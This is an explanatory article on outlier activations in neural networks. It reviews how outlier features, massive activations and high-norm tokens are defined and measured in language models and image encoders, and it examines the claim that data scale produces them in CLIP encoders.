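# Do Outlier Activations in Neural Networks Come from Data Scale, Architecture or Language?

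## Outlier activations and the data-scale claim

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a picture, into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. In many trained networks, a handful of these numbers, called outlier activations, are far larger than the rest. Researchers first studied outliers in language models, which predict text, and later found them in image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that a classifier or a search engine can use. The first image encoders in which researchers reported outliers had learned from captioned pictures collected from the web, in most cases hundreds of millions of them. Encoders of the same designs trained on ImageNet-1k, a labelled collection of about 1.3 million pictures, seemed to lack outliers. The difference could come from the amount and variety of the data, the design of the networks, the captions,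 or something in the training procedure that differed along with these.

### Activations, tokens and layers

An activation is one number in a network's internal state while it processes an input. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, treat the input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small square patches in an image. Each token has a vector of activations. A feature dimension is one coordinate of that vector, the same one for every token and input.

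The state after a layer is a table with a row for each token and a column for each feature dimension. An outlier feature is a column whose entries are far larger than those in other columns across many tokens or inputs. A massive activation is a single cell with an enormous value. A high-norm token is an image patch whose row, taken as a vector, has a much larger norm than the rows of other patches.

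Transformers mix information between rows by self-attention, which gives each token a weighted average of information from the tokens in the sequence, with positive weights that sum to one. A residual connection then adds the result of a layer to the layer's input instead of replacing it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

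where $h_\ell$ is the table after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the computation that the layer performs. Because layers only add, a large number that enters the table early stays there until a later layer cancels it. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), massive activations appear at layer 2 and keep nearly the same value until layer 30.

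Normalisation layers control the scale of activations. One kind, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies each feature dimension by a learned factor. Massive activations arise despite these layers because normalisation changes the input to a layer and leaves the running sum untouched.

### The discovery in language models

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, came upon outlier features while trying to save memory by running large language models with 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers, a step known as quantisation. Earlier 8-bit methods for transformers had been tested only on models with fewer than 350 million parameters, and the standard methods stopped working somewhere in the billions of parameters.

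The simplest of these methods finds the largest absolute value in a block of numbers, scales the block so that this value becomes 127, and rounds everything to whole numbers:

$$x_{\text{int8}} = \text{round}\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max|x|}\right).$$

An ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes 8 if the largest entry is 3, but 0 if the largest entry is 60, which erases the information it carried. Using a separate scale for each token does not help much, because the outliers sit in the same few columns of almost every row.

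Dettmers and colleagues traced these columns through models of increasing size and found values up to 20 times larger than those in other dimensions, at first in about a quarter of the layers. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rose from 35% to 75%. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlying values, all in six feature dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

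LLM.int8() multiplies the outlier dimensions in 16-bit arithmetic and the other 99.9% of values in 8-bit. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a simple method that used 8-bit arithmetic for all values raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while the mixed method kept it at 12.45.

Dettmers and colleagues also found that the spread of outliers appears to jump suddenly when plotted against the number of parameters, but is smooth when plotted against perplexity. The number of outlier features rises steadily as models get better at predicting text. They concluded that size was only one of several factors, and mentioned the amount and quality of training data as others that affect perplexity. However, they analysed existing models and did not vary the data by itself. They credit earlier studies, from 2019 onwards, with noticing outliers, some of which had linked the effect to layer normalisation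 or to how often each token occurs in the training text.

Outliers also complicate attempts to read a network's internals. The largest numbers in a state are the ones a researcher is likely to notice first, and they may say almost nothing about the input. Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, and the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead fixed the same four numbers at their average values, accuracy was 68.94%. The model needed the numbers but used them as constants. In image transformers, a common tool is the attention map, a picture of how much weight the network puts on each patch. A few extreme patches can leave the rest of such a map too faint to read, as Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*

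### Image encoders and how they learn

Most of the evidence comes from two types of image encoder, ResNets and vision transformers. A ResNet is a convolutional network with residual connections. It slides small learned filters across the image and combines neighbouring regions step by step. It has no tokens and, in its standard form, no attention. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. Most versions also add a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image.

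Either design can learn in several ways. In supervised training, every image has a label, and the network adjusts its parameters to make the correct label more probable. Self-supervised training uses only images. In *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives a different crop of the same image. The student also learns to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's.

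*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (OpenAI, 2021) introduced CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images. For each batch of pairs, training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between mismatched pairs. The trained model can classify images "zero-shot", without labelled examples, by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of the class names. Researchers use "CLIP" for both OpenAI's models and the technique. OpenAI's image encoders include vision transformers and ResNets, but the ResNets also use attention in a final step that pools the image into one vector.

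### The training sets

ImageNet-1k is the 1,000-class selection from a 2012 competition. The full ImageNet collection has 21,841 classes, which some researchers shorten to 22k and others, as in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021), to 21k. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) created a third set, ImageNet-Captions, by recovering the original titles, descriptions and tags of ImageNet-1k pictures from Flickr. Researchers can use it to train a CLIP model and a supervised model on identical pictures, to separate the effect of captions from the effect of images.

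The larger captioned sets come from the open web. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) describe CC-12M in *Conceptual 12M*. They gathered images with their alt-text, the description a web page attaches to a picture, and loosened the filters of an earlier set to cover rarer subjects. According to OpenAI's *The YFCC100M Subset*, YFCC-15M is the part of a 100-million-item Flickr collection that has English titles or descriptions.

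OpenAI built the training dataset for its CLIP models by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, taking at most 20,000 pairs per query. It never released the dataset, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. The volunteer organisation LAION built public substitutes, described in *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). LAION took images and alt-text from a public archive of web pages and used OpenAI's CLIP to remove pairs whose image and text did not match.

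LVD-142M, the training set of DINOv2, has no captions. Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion web images and kept those most similar to images in curated collections, including ImageNet-22k. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reports that roughly 100 million of the 142 million images are similar to ImageNet. So although the set is over a hundred times larger than ImageNet-1k, much of it covers similar subjects.

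| Training set | Size | What accompanies the images | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 463,622 images | Labels and Flickr text | Fang and colleagues |
| ImageNet-1k | About 1.28 million images | Labels | *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* |
| CC-12M | 12,423,374 pairs | Alt-text | Changpinyo and colleagues |
| ImageNet-22k | 14,197,122 images | Labels | *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* |
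| YFCC-15M | 14,829,396 images | Flickr titles and descriptions | OpenAI |
| LVD-142M | 142 million images | Nothing | Oquab and colleagues |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million pairs | Web text | *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* |
| LAION-400M | 413 million pairs | Alt-text | Schuhmann and colleagues (2021) |
| LAION-2B | 2.32 billion pairs | English alt-text | Schuhmann and colleagues (2022) |

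The largest set is about 5,000 times the size of the smallest. CC-12M, ImageNet-22k and YFCC-15M are within about a fifth of one another in number of images, so they are useful for comparing labels with captions.

### The claim and its rivals

The data-scale claim grew out of research into why CLIP models lose much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained models when the test images change, for example from photographs to sketches. Fang and colleagues had traced this robustness to the diversity of the training images and found that captions and the number of images contributed little, but nobody knew what the diverse data changed inside the networks. Researchers at Apple and the University of Cambridge looked for an answer in the encoders' final activations and reported outlier features in *Robust Multimodal Models Have Outlier Features and Encode More Concepts* (2023). They extended the study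 to 39 encoders in its final version, *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024). To their knowledge, nobody had observed outlier features outside language models and transformers before.

Crabbé and colleagues suggest that outlier features result from training on larger and more diverse data, rather than from language or the transformer design. They argue by elimination. CLIP ResNets have outlier features, so a transformer does not seem necessary. CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions lack them, so training with captions does not seem to be enough. Supervised encoders of both designs, trained on ImageNet-1k, also lack them, which leaves the size and variety of the training data as the explanation. This last step assumes that the encoders with outlier features do not differ from the others in any other way that could produce those features.

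Three other explanations compete with this one. Outliers may come from the architecture, for instance from normalisation layers or from attention, whose weights must sum to one even when there is no useful information to gather. They may come from language supervision, that is, from training a model to match images to text rather than training it on labels or on images alone. Or they may come from the optimiser, the rule that uses errors to update the parameters, and from settings such as the learning rate. In a 2023 study of language models, which Crabbé and colleagues cite, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah thought the widely used optimiser Adam was the most likely source.

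## Kinds of outlier and how they are measured

A network can have outlier features without massive activations, or high-norm tokens without either. The three tables below show how the patterns differ. Each table changes one part of the same invented state, which has four tokens and five feature dimensions.

An outlier feature fills a column:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
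| Token 1 | 0.4 | −1.1 | **8.1** | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Token 2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | **9.0** | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Token 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | **7.4** | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Token 4 | −0.9 | 0.6 | **8.6** | −0.4 | 0.7 |

A massive activation occupies one cell:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.4 | −1.1 | **900** | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Token 2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Token 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
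| Token 4 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

A high-norm token is a long row. Here every entry of Token 3 is ten times larger than before:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Token 2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Token 3 | **8** | **−2** | **−5** | **12** | **1** |
| Token 4 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

### Outlier features

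Dettmers and colleagues count a feature dimension as an outlier if its activations reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of a transformer's layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose the magnitude threshold because 8-bit rounding stopped doing damage once they kept every feature with a value of 6 or more in 16-bit arithmetic. They set the two percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have only one outlier feature. The next candidate in that model appeared in only one layer, so the cutoff clearly separated the two.

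The other feature dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. Outlier features varied a lot in size. The most common one had a median value of 7 in a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters and a median magnitude of 58 in a model with 13 billion. Most outlier features were always positive or always negative.

These thresholds do not carry over well to other models. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied them to its own language models with 6 billion parameters and found no outlier features, whereas Dettmers and colleagues had counted six in GPT-J, a model of the same size. The paper then lowered the magnitude threshold to 4.2, the lowest value that gave exactly one outlier feature in its smallest model. Most of its model variants still had none, so the models probably did differ from GPT-J, and the threshold only partly explains the different counts. The paper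 also tried a relative rule, which counts a value as large if it exceeds the mean by a chosen number of standard deviations.

### Massive activations

Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same state. They describe this definition as loose, and LLaMA2-7B has a borderline case. In one of its states, the median magnitude was 0.2 and the five largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157. The fifth is above 100 but only about 800 times the median, and Sun and colleagues count at most four massive activations in this model. The cutoff is clearer in LLaMA2-13B, where the two largest magnitudes were 1,264 and 781 and the next was 51.

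Like outlier features, massive activations occur in fixed columns, which in LLaMA2-7B are feature dimensions 1415 and 2533. But they occur in very few rows. In LLaMA2-7B these are the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break, and in LLaMA2-13B only the first token.

Sun and colleagues checked whether these columns were also outlier features. They applied the criteria of Dettmers and colleagues to 100 texts and counted a column as an outlier feature if it met them in more than 90. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. This can happen because the criteria require large values at 6% or more of the tokens, which is about 246 tokens in a text of 4,096. A column that is enormous at two tokens and ordinary at the rest falls far short of that.

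But the definitions allow overlap, and the kinds of outlier may be less distinct in other models. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found feature dimensions in GPT2-Medium that were outliers at every token position, with the most extreme values at the first token.

Later work such as *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also covers outliers in a network's weights and attention scores, and distinguishes them from outliers in activations. The data-scale claim is only about activations.

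### High-norm tokens

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, measured the norms of patch tokens at the output of DINOv2 ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. Most norms were between 0 and 100, but a small, separate group was far higher. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of tokens exceeded it. They note that the right cutoff can vary between models.

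Each token in this model has 1,536 entries, so a norm of 150 requires a typical entry of only about 3.8 (150 divided by the square root of 1,536). A token can therefore pass the cutoff without any unusually large entry, though a single massive activation of several hundred is also enough to push it over 150.

Baxevanakis and colleagues replaced the fixed cutoff with the 98th percentile of each model's norms. This adapts to models with different scales, but it always selects 2% of tokens, even when the norms form a single group. For example, they applied it to the smallest DINOv2 model, which shows no high-norm tokens in their maps, and used the selected tokens as a comparison case. A percentile cutoff can pick out the tokens with the largest norms, but to find out whether a model has high-norm tokens, a researcher has to check whether the norms form two groups.

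### Activation kurtosis

Fixed thresholds also depend on the overall scale of the activations. If every number in a state doubles, more of them pass 6 or 100, although none stands out more than before. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, wanted a measure without a threshold to tune, and chose kurtosis. For a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

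$$K(h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

The fourth power gives extreme entries far more weight than moderate ones. Entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution have a kurtosis of about 3, and a few dominant entries make it much higher. Crabbé and colleagues compute the kurtosis of the encoder's output for each image, average it over the ImageNet test images, and take a value far above 3 as a sign of outlier features.

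Consider a vector with 512 entries, of which 511 are Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and one has the value $a$. The average fourth power of such noise is 3. Ignoring the slight shift in the mean,

$$K \approx \frac{(511 \times 3 + a^4)/512}{\left((511 + a^2)/512\right)^2}.$$

If $a$ is 10, the numerator is 11,533/512, or about 22.5, and the denominator is the square of 611/512, or about 1.42, so the kurtosis is about 16. If $a$ is 18, the numerator is about 208 and the denominator is about 2.66, so the kurtosis is about 78.

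As $a$ grows further, the noise becomes negligible. The numerator approaches $a^4/512$ and the denominator $a^4/512^2$, so the ratio approaches 512, the length $d$ of the vector. Subtracting the mean exactly gives a limit of $d - 2 + 1/(d-1)$, or about 510.

This ceiling makes it hard to compare encoders whose output vectors have different lengths. Kaul and colleagues use the same model of one large entry plus noise and conclude that kurtosis grows in proportion to vector length, so larger transformers should have higher kurtosis. That is true if the large entry dominates the vector. If its size is fixed and more moderate, kurtosis can fall as the vector gets longer. For example, an entry of 18 gives a kurtosis of 78 among 512 entries but about 61 among 1,024.

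Kurtosis is also a poor guide to how many entries are large. If eight of the 512 entries are equally large and the rest are negligible, kurtosis cannot rise much above 60. If instead a quarter of the entries are equally large and have the same sign, it is about 2.3, lower than for pure noise.

A kurtosis near 3 also does not rule out an outlier feature under the thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues. If the other entries are unit-variance noise, a single entry of 6 gives a kurtosis of about 4.8 in a vector of 512 entries, but only about 3.3 in a vector of 4,096.

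### How rotation can hide an outlier

The entries of a vector depend on the axes used to describe it, called the basis. Rotating the basis can change the vector (10, 0, 0, 0) to (5, 5, 5, 5). Its length is still 10 and it carries the same information, but no entry stands out.

A random rotation in $d$ dimensions spreads out a large entry, giving each new coordinate roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of it. In the example, the entry of 18 contributes about 0.8 to each of the 512 coordinates, which is less than the noise, and the kurtosis falls from 78 to about 3.

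Elhage and colleagues used this fact to study why outlier features exist. In theory, the feature dimensions of a transformer's running sum should have no special role. Every layer reads from the sum and writes to it through matrices, and training could just as well have produced rotated versions of these matrices. The network would then represent each property of the input by a random direction. The entries of a random direction behave like samples from a Gaussian distribution, and sums of Gaussian numbers are also Gaussian, so the kurtosis should be about 3.

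The kurtosis was far higher in the tested model, which had 200 million parameters and 1,280 feature dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 feature dimensions exceeded a magnitude of 6 at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. After a fixed random rotation was applied to the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

They also trained a model with normalisation that treats all feature dimensions alike, then rotated the whole network. They multiplied every matrix that reads from the running sum by a random rotation, and every matrix that writes to it by the inverse. The model's error in predicting text barely changed, so two networks can compute the same function even if only one has outlier features. Something in training must favour the original axes, which makes them what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis.

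High kurtosis is good evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the properties a network represents could themselves follow a Gaussian distribution. For image encoders, a kurtosis near 3 means that no small group of coordinates dominates the output, but a single direction spread across many coordinates could still do so. High-norm tokens do not raise this problem, because rotation does not change a vector's length.

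### Privileged directions

Crabbé and colleagues have a second measure that does not depend on the axes. It concerns the encoder together with a linear classifier, a matrix $W$ that turns the encoder's output into one score per class. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks $W$ into a set of perpendicular directions $v_i$ in the output space, each with a strength $\sigma_i$. The importance of a direction is

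$$\text{Importance}(i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\cos(v_i, h^{(n)})\right|,$$

where $h^{(n)}$ is the encoder's output for image $n$. The first factor is the direction's share of the classifier's total strength. The second is how closely the outputs line up with the direction, on average over $N$ images. Crabbé and colleagues divide the largest importance by the average one, and call a direction privileged if its importance is far above average.

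They introduced this measure because a classifier might not use an outlier feature, however large it is. A direction can also be privileged when no coordinate of the encoder's output stands out, if the classifier gives that direction a very large weight. A privileged direction is therefore not enough to show that an encoder has outlier features.

### Averaging over tokens and inputs

An outlier feature is by definition a dimension that has unusually large values across many inputs. The average kurtosis that Crabbé and colleagues report does not directly show whether the dimension stays the same, because they compute kurtosis for each image separately. The average would be just as high if the largest value were in a different dimension for every image.

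He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, average in the other order. For each feature dimension $j$ they first compute its typical size over $n$ tokens or inputs, and then compare these sizes:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}X_{\alpha,j}^2}, \qquad K_{\text{features}} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

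Here $X_{\alpha,j}$ is the activation in row $\alpha$ and column $j$. The result is 1 if all feature dimensions have the same typical size, and approaches $d$ if one dominates. This measure and the one Elhage and colleagues use are both called kurtosis, but without outliers this one equals 1 and theirs equals 3. He and colleagues also use the max-median ratio, which is the largest magnitude in a row divided by the row's median magnitude, usually averaged over rows.

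The order of averaging matters a great deal for massive activations. In a table of unit-variance noise with 2,048 tokens and 4,096 feature dimensions, setting one cell to 2,000 raises the average kurtosis per token only from 3 to about 5, because the other 2,047 rows are unchanged. The same change raises the measure of He and colleagues from 1 to about 430, because the squared value of that cell outweighs everything else in its column. A high value on their measure can therefore come from an outlier feature or from a single massive activation.

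| Measure | Outlier feature | Massive activation | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues | Yes | No, too few tokens | Not usually, too few tokens |
| Thresholds of Sun and colleagues | Rarely, most values are below 100 | Yes | Only if one entry is enormous |
| Kurtosis per vector, then averaged | Yes, if few features dominate | Weakly, if most tokens have none | No, if all entries grow together |
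| Kurtosis over features (He and colleagues) | Yes, if few features dominate | Yes, if large enough | No, if all entries grow together |
| Max-median ratio, averaged over rows | Yes | Weakly, if most tokens have none | No, if all entries grow together |
| Norm of each token | No, all rows grow longer | Yes | Yes |

### Where in the network to measure

Normalisation layers affect these measures differently. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation leaves kurtosis unchanged, because the formula for kurtosis already includes both steps, though the learned factors that follow can change it. The same operation gives every row a length of $\sqrt{d}$, which removes the difference in norm between high-norm tokens and the rest. It also limits each entry to at most $\sqrt{d}$. In LLaMA2-7B, where $d$ is 4,096, the limit is 64, so no activation could pass the threshold of 100 before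 the learned factors are applied.

For this reason, it matters where each group measured activations. Sun and colleagues measure the running sum between layers, and Baxevanakis and colleagues measure norms before the final normalisation layer. Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the matrix multiplications that they wanted to run in 8-bit arithmetic. In most modern language models, a normalisation layer comes directly before many of these multiplications, so a value of 6 there can't be compared directly with a value of 100 in the running sum.

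Whether a model appears to have massive activations can depend on which layer is examined. In DINOv2 ViT-L, the second-largest DINOv2 model, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the later layers but none in the output of the last one, so examining only that output would miss them. In the same model, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that received extreme attention in the last layer but whose vectors at its output were not unusually long. The disappearance of massive activations at the output would explain this, since the last layer computes attention from its input, where they are still present. In DINOv2 ViT-g, by contrast, high-norm tokens separate from the others at around layer 15 and are still present at the output.

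The result also depends on which tokens are measured. In OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L and in DINOv2 ViT-L, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in patch tokens, at positions that changed from image to image. In a version of DINOv2 ViT-g trained with registers, which are extra tokens that do not stand for any part of the image, the massive activations were all in one fixed register. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches, instead had one feature dimension that was large at every token. Crabbé and colleagues measured only the encoder's final output, one vector per image. They chose it because the classifier uses it, and because CLIP models and versions of them trained further on ImageNet-1k differed most in the last layer. A vision transformer can have a kurtosis of 3 in this vector and still have high-norm patches, or massive activations in its middle layers. Crabbé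 and colleagues nevertheless describe massive activations as closely related to outlier features, and cite Sun and colleagues' results as support for the data-scale claim.

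## CLIP encoders compared with ImageNet-trained encoders

Crabbé and colleagues compared CLIP encoders trained on web images with less robust encoders of the same architectures. A property found only in the robust encoders could help explain, or at least predict, their robustness.

The web-trained encoders came from OpenCLIP, a public repository of CLIP models, and covered five designs: ResNet50, ResNet101, and the vision transformers ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. In the transformers' names, B and L mean "base" and "large", and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. Each encoder was trained on OpenAI's own set, YFCC-15M, CC-12M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B or DataComp, another collection of captioned web images. Not every combination of design and training set was available, so this group had 16 encoders.

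Three other groups served as comparisons:

| Group | Encoders | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 16 | Matching web images to captions |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 16 | The same, then ten passes over ImageNet-1k with labels |
| Supervised | 4 | ImageNet-1k with labels, from scratch |
| ImageNet-Captions CLIP | 3 | Matching ImageNet-1k pictures to their Flickr text |

The supervised group has one encoder for each design except ViT-L/14. Its two vision transformers came pretrained from a public software library. CLIP's ResNets differ slightly from the standard design, for example in their attention pooling. Crabbé and colleagues knew of no published ImageNet-trained weights for the modified version, so they trained these two encoders themselves, for 90 passes over the data. The three ImageNet-Captions encoders are all ResNet50s. One learned from image titles, another from titles and descriptions,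 and the third from titles, descriptions and tags.

Crabbé and colleagues ran the ImageNet test images through all 39 encoders and analysed the final output vectors.

### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on altered versions of it too, so accuracy on the altered versions is a poor measure of robustness by itself. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on an altered one, and a second that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the altered test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

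Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy by first estimating the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy. They plotted shifted accuracy against standard accuracy for 78 models trained on ImageNet-1k without any special technique for robustness. The points lay close to a straight line on a logit scale, which stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. A model's effective robustness is its height above this line, in percentage points of shifted accuracy.

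Crabbé and colleagues write this as

$$\text{ER} = \text{ACC}(S) - \text{logit}^{-1}\big[\beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{ACC}(I)) + \beta_0\big], \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where $\text{ACC}(I)$ is accuracy on the ImageNet test set and $\text{ACC}(S)$ is average accuracy on five shifted sets. ImageNet-V2 is a repeat of the original test set with newly collected pictures. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R has art and other renditions of 200 of the classes. ObjectNet has photographs of objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against random backgrounds. ImageNet-A has natural photographs that an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 got wrong. Using the accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected, Crabbé and colleagues found a slope $\beta_1$ of 0.76 and an intercept $\beta_0$ of −1.49, with a correlation of 0.99.

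OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scores 68% on ImageNet and 60% on the shifted sets. The line predicts its shifted accuracy as follows:

$$\text{logit}(0.68) = \ln\frac{0.68}{0.32} \approx 0.754$$

$$0.76 \times 0.754 - 1.49 \approx -0.917$$

$$\text{logit}^{-1}(-0.917) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.917}} \approx 0.286$$

An ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 29% of the shifted images right, so the effective robustness is about 31 points. The supervised ViT-B/16 scores higher on ImageNet (80%) but only 41% on the shifted sets. An ordinary model with that ImageNet accuracy would score 39% on them, so the ViT's effective robustness is 2 points.

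Robustness gains as large as CLIP's were new. Taori and colleagues had evaluated 204 models, and most of the accurate ones were close to a line that predicted shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. The main exceptions had trained on far more data than ImageNet-1k, but they beat the prediction by only 1 or 2 points. More data did not always help, since a ResNet101 trained on 300 million images at Google was slightly below the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* later reported that zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy.

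However, the measure may overstate CLIP's robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the ImageNet test set resembles the training data of ImageNet models but not that of CLIP. A CLIP model's ImageNet score may therefore understate its accuracy on images like those it trained on, and the line would then predict too low an accuracy on shifted data. Predictions are usually better when they use several reference test sets that together cover the training data of all the models.

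Effective robustness also depends on the kinds of pictures in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that changing the mix of image styles in CLIP's training data changed effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but hardly affected it on natural photographs. Those two datasets make up two fifths of the average that Crabbé and colleagues use, so part of the robustness they report may be familiarity with drawings and artwork.

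### Kurtosis and fine-tuning

Crabbé and colleagues noticed that some entries in the output vectors of robust encoders were much larger than average. To measure this, they computed the kurtosis of each vector, which is about 3 when no small group of entries dominates. The first version of their paper, from October 2023, covered four of the five designs and did not yet include the ImageNet-Captions encoders. The table shows that version's results for kurtosis and effective robustness (ER, in points), before and after fine-tuning.

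| Encoder | Training data | Kurtosis | Kurtosis, fine-tuned | ER | ER, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | OpenAI | 73.6 | 4.6 | 21 | 8 |
| ResNet50 | YFCC-15M | 8.0 | 3.9 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | CC-12M | 8.2 | 4.0 | 14 | 7 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k labels | 2.9 | – | Under 1 | – |
| ResNet101 | OpenAI | 32.1 | 3.4 | 24 | 11 |
| ResNet101 | YFCC-15M | 7.3 | 3.5 | 9 | 3 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet-1k labels | 2.9 | – | Under 1 | – |
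| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 81.0 | 3.4 | 31 | 14 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 10.9 | 3.4 | 24 | 13 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 25.2 | 3.7 | 26 | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 24.3 | 3.1 | 27 | 15 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k labels | 4.2 | – | 2 | – |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 74.6 | 3.1 | 24 | 10 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 19.5 | 3.1 | 24 | 13 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 12.1 | 3.2 | 27 | 12 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-1k labels | 3.9 | – | 1 | – |

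All 12 zero-shot encoders have a kurtosis above 7, while the four supervised encoders have values between 2.9 and 4.2. The highest value, 81.0, is close to that of the example vector in the previous section, which has one entry of 18 and 511 entries of ordinary noise.

Fine-tuning for only ten passes over ImageNet-1k at a low learning rate reduced the output kurtosis of every encoder to between 3.1 and 4.6. It also raised the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 68% to 81%, so an encoder evidently does not need outlier features in its output to classify ImageNet well. Training on hundreds of millions of web images does not guarantee outlier features either, since the fine-tuned encoders had learned from the same images, and output kurtosis also depends on what the encoder learned last.

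The pattern held for CoCa models, which learn to write captions as well as to match them to images. Crabbé and colleagues tested two CoCa encoders trained on LAION-2B. After fine-tuning, kurtosis fell from 12.0 to 3.6 in the ViT-B/32 and from 15.5 to 4.6 in the ViT-L/14.

They also blended each zero-shot encoder with its fine-tuned version by averaging their weights,

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}},$$

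and measured the blends as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. For the OpenAI and LAION encoders, kurtosis and effective robustness both fell gradually. For the YFCC-15M and CC-12M encoders, effective robustness rose until $\alpha$ was 0.4 and then declined, and kurtosis began to fall substantially after the same point. This is better evidence of a link than the two endpoints alone. But everything else that fine-tuning changes also varies along the path, so the experiment doesn't show that outlier features make an encoder robust.

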